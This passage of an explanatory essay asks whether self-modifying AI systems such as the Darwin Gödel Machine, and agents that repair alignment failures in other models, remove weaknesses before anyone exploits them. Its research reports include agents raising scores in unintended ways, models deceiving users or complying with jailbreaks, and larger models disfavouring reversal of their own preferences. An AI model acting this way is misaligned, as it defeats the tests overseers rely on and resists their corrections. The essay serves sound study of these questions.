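In each round, the system selects one or more versions of itself from an archive, lets them modify their own code, and tests the new versions. It adds useful ones to the archive and discards the rest. Because it keeps many versions, it can return to an older one if later changes stop producing improvements. In the 2025 system, the program could not change how it selected versions to modify or how it managed the archive.

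Researchers have since relaxed some of these limits. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes a successor called the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which scores a version by how well all its descendants perform. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a system called Hyperagents can also edit the procedure it uses to improve itself.

These systems can change themselves, as Omohundro's argument requires, but they choose changes by test results. Suppose a fault appears in one situation out of 10,000 and a test contains 200 situations drawn at random. The test has a 2% chance of including one that reveals the fault. The other 98% of the time, removing the fault doesn't improve the score, so the system has no reason to prefer the fixed version. If the fix makes the program slightly slower at other tasks, selection will favour keeping the fault.

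A program could overcome this limit by writing new tests for situations it hasn't met. That would be the foresight Omohundro described, but the Darwin Gödel Machine's selection process rewards it only if it also raises scores on the existing tests.

### AI systems that repair other models

Developers have started to use AI systems to find repairs as well. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave AI agents ten known failures in language models to fix. These included deceiving users, flattering them, and complying with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The agents proposed training methods and data, tested the results on safety benchmarks, and tried again. They also had to preserve the model's general abilities.

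The agents found improvements for all ten failures. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, while human researchers closed 20%. For example, if the original model had behaved honestly in 40% of tests, the agents would have raised this to 91% and the human researchers to 52%. The best methods also worked on tests that the agents had not used and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

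This is better than KataGo's result, because the repairs also worked on cases outside the training process. But those cases were further tests of known failures. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an earlier system that also started from known problems and reduced flattery, political bias and some jailbreaks with little human help. Neither result shows that an agent would find a weakness nobody had thought to measure.

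Using test scores to guide repairs can also create problems. In related work on automated research, Anthropic found that agents sometimes raised their scores in ways the researchers had neither anticipated nor wanted, and concluded that choosing good measures was now a greater obstacle than generating ideas or carrying them out. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that the mistakes left in such research will tend to be those that human reviewers are least likely to catch, since training and testing remove the ones they do catch. An opponent that looks where the reviewers did not might therefore find more to exploit than the test scores suggest.

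### Repair before any loss

No system in these cases foresaw that someone might exploit it and removed the weakness on its own initiative. Researchers found KataGo's blind spot, and its developer chose the training positions. Anthropic changed the shop after customers had already got cheap cubes. The Darwin Gödel Machine changed its own code, but its designers built it to do so and chose the tests. The automated researchers worked on other models' failures, which people had selected.

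These projects were not designed to test Omohundro's prediction, so they are weak evidence against it. Researchers could test it directly by giving an agent a circular preference, some money, and the ability to edit its own instructions. They would mention that it might meet traders, but not tell it to look for faults. If the agent removed the circular preference before anyone offered it a trade, and agents that expected no traders kept theirs, that would support his argument.

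Such an agent might also notice that its preferences are circular and keep them. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models gave lower ratings to futures in which their own preferences, especially strong ones, had been reversed. They did not find that the models actively resisted such changes. But if these ratings guide what a model does, a more capable model might be better at finding its circular preferences and less willing to give any of them up.
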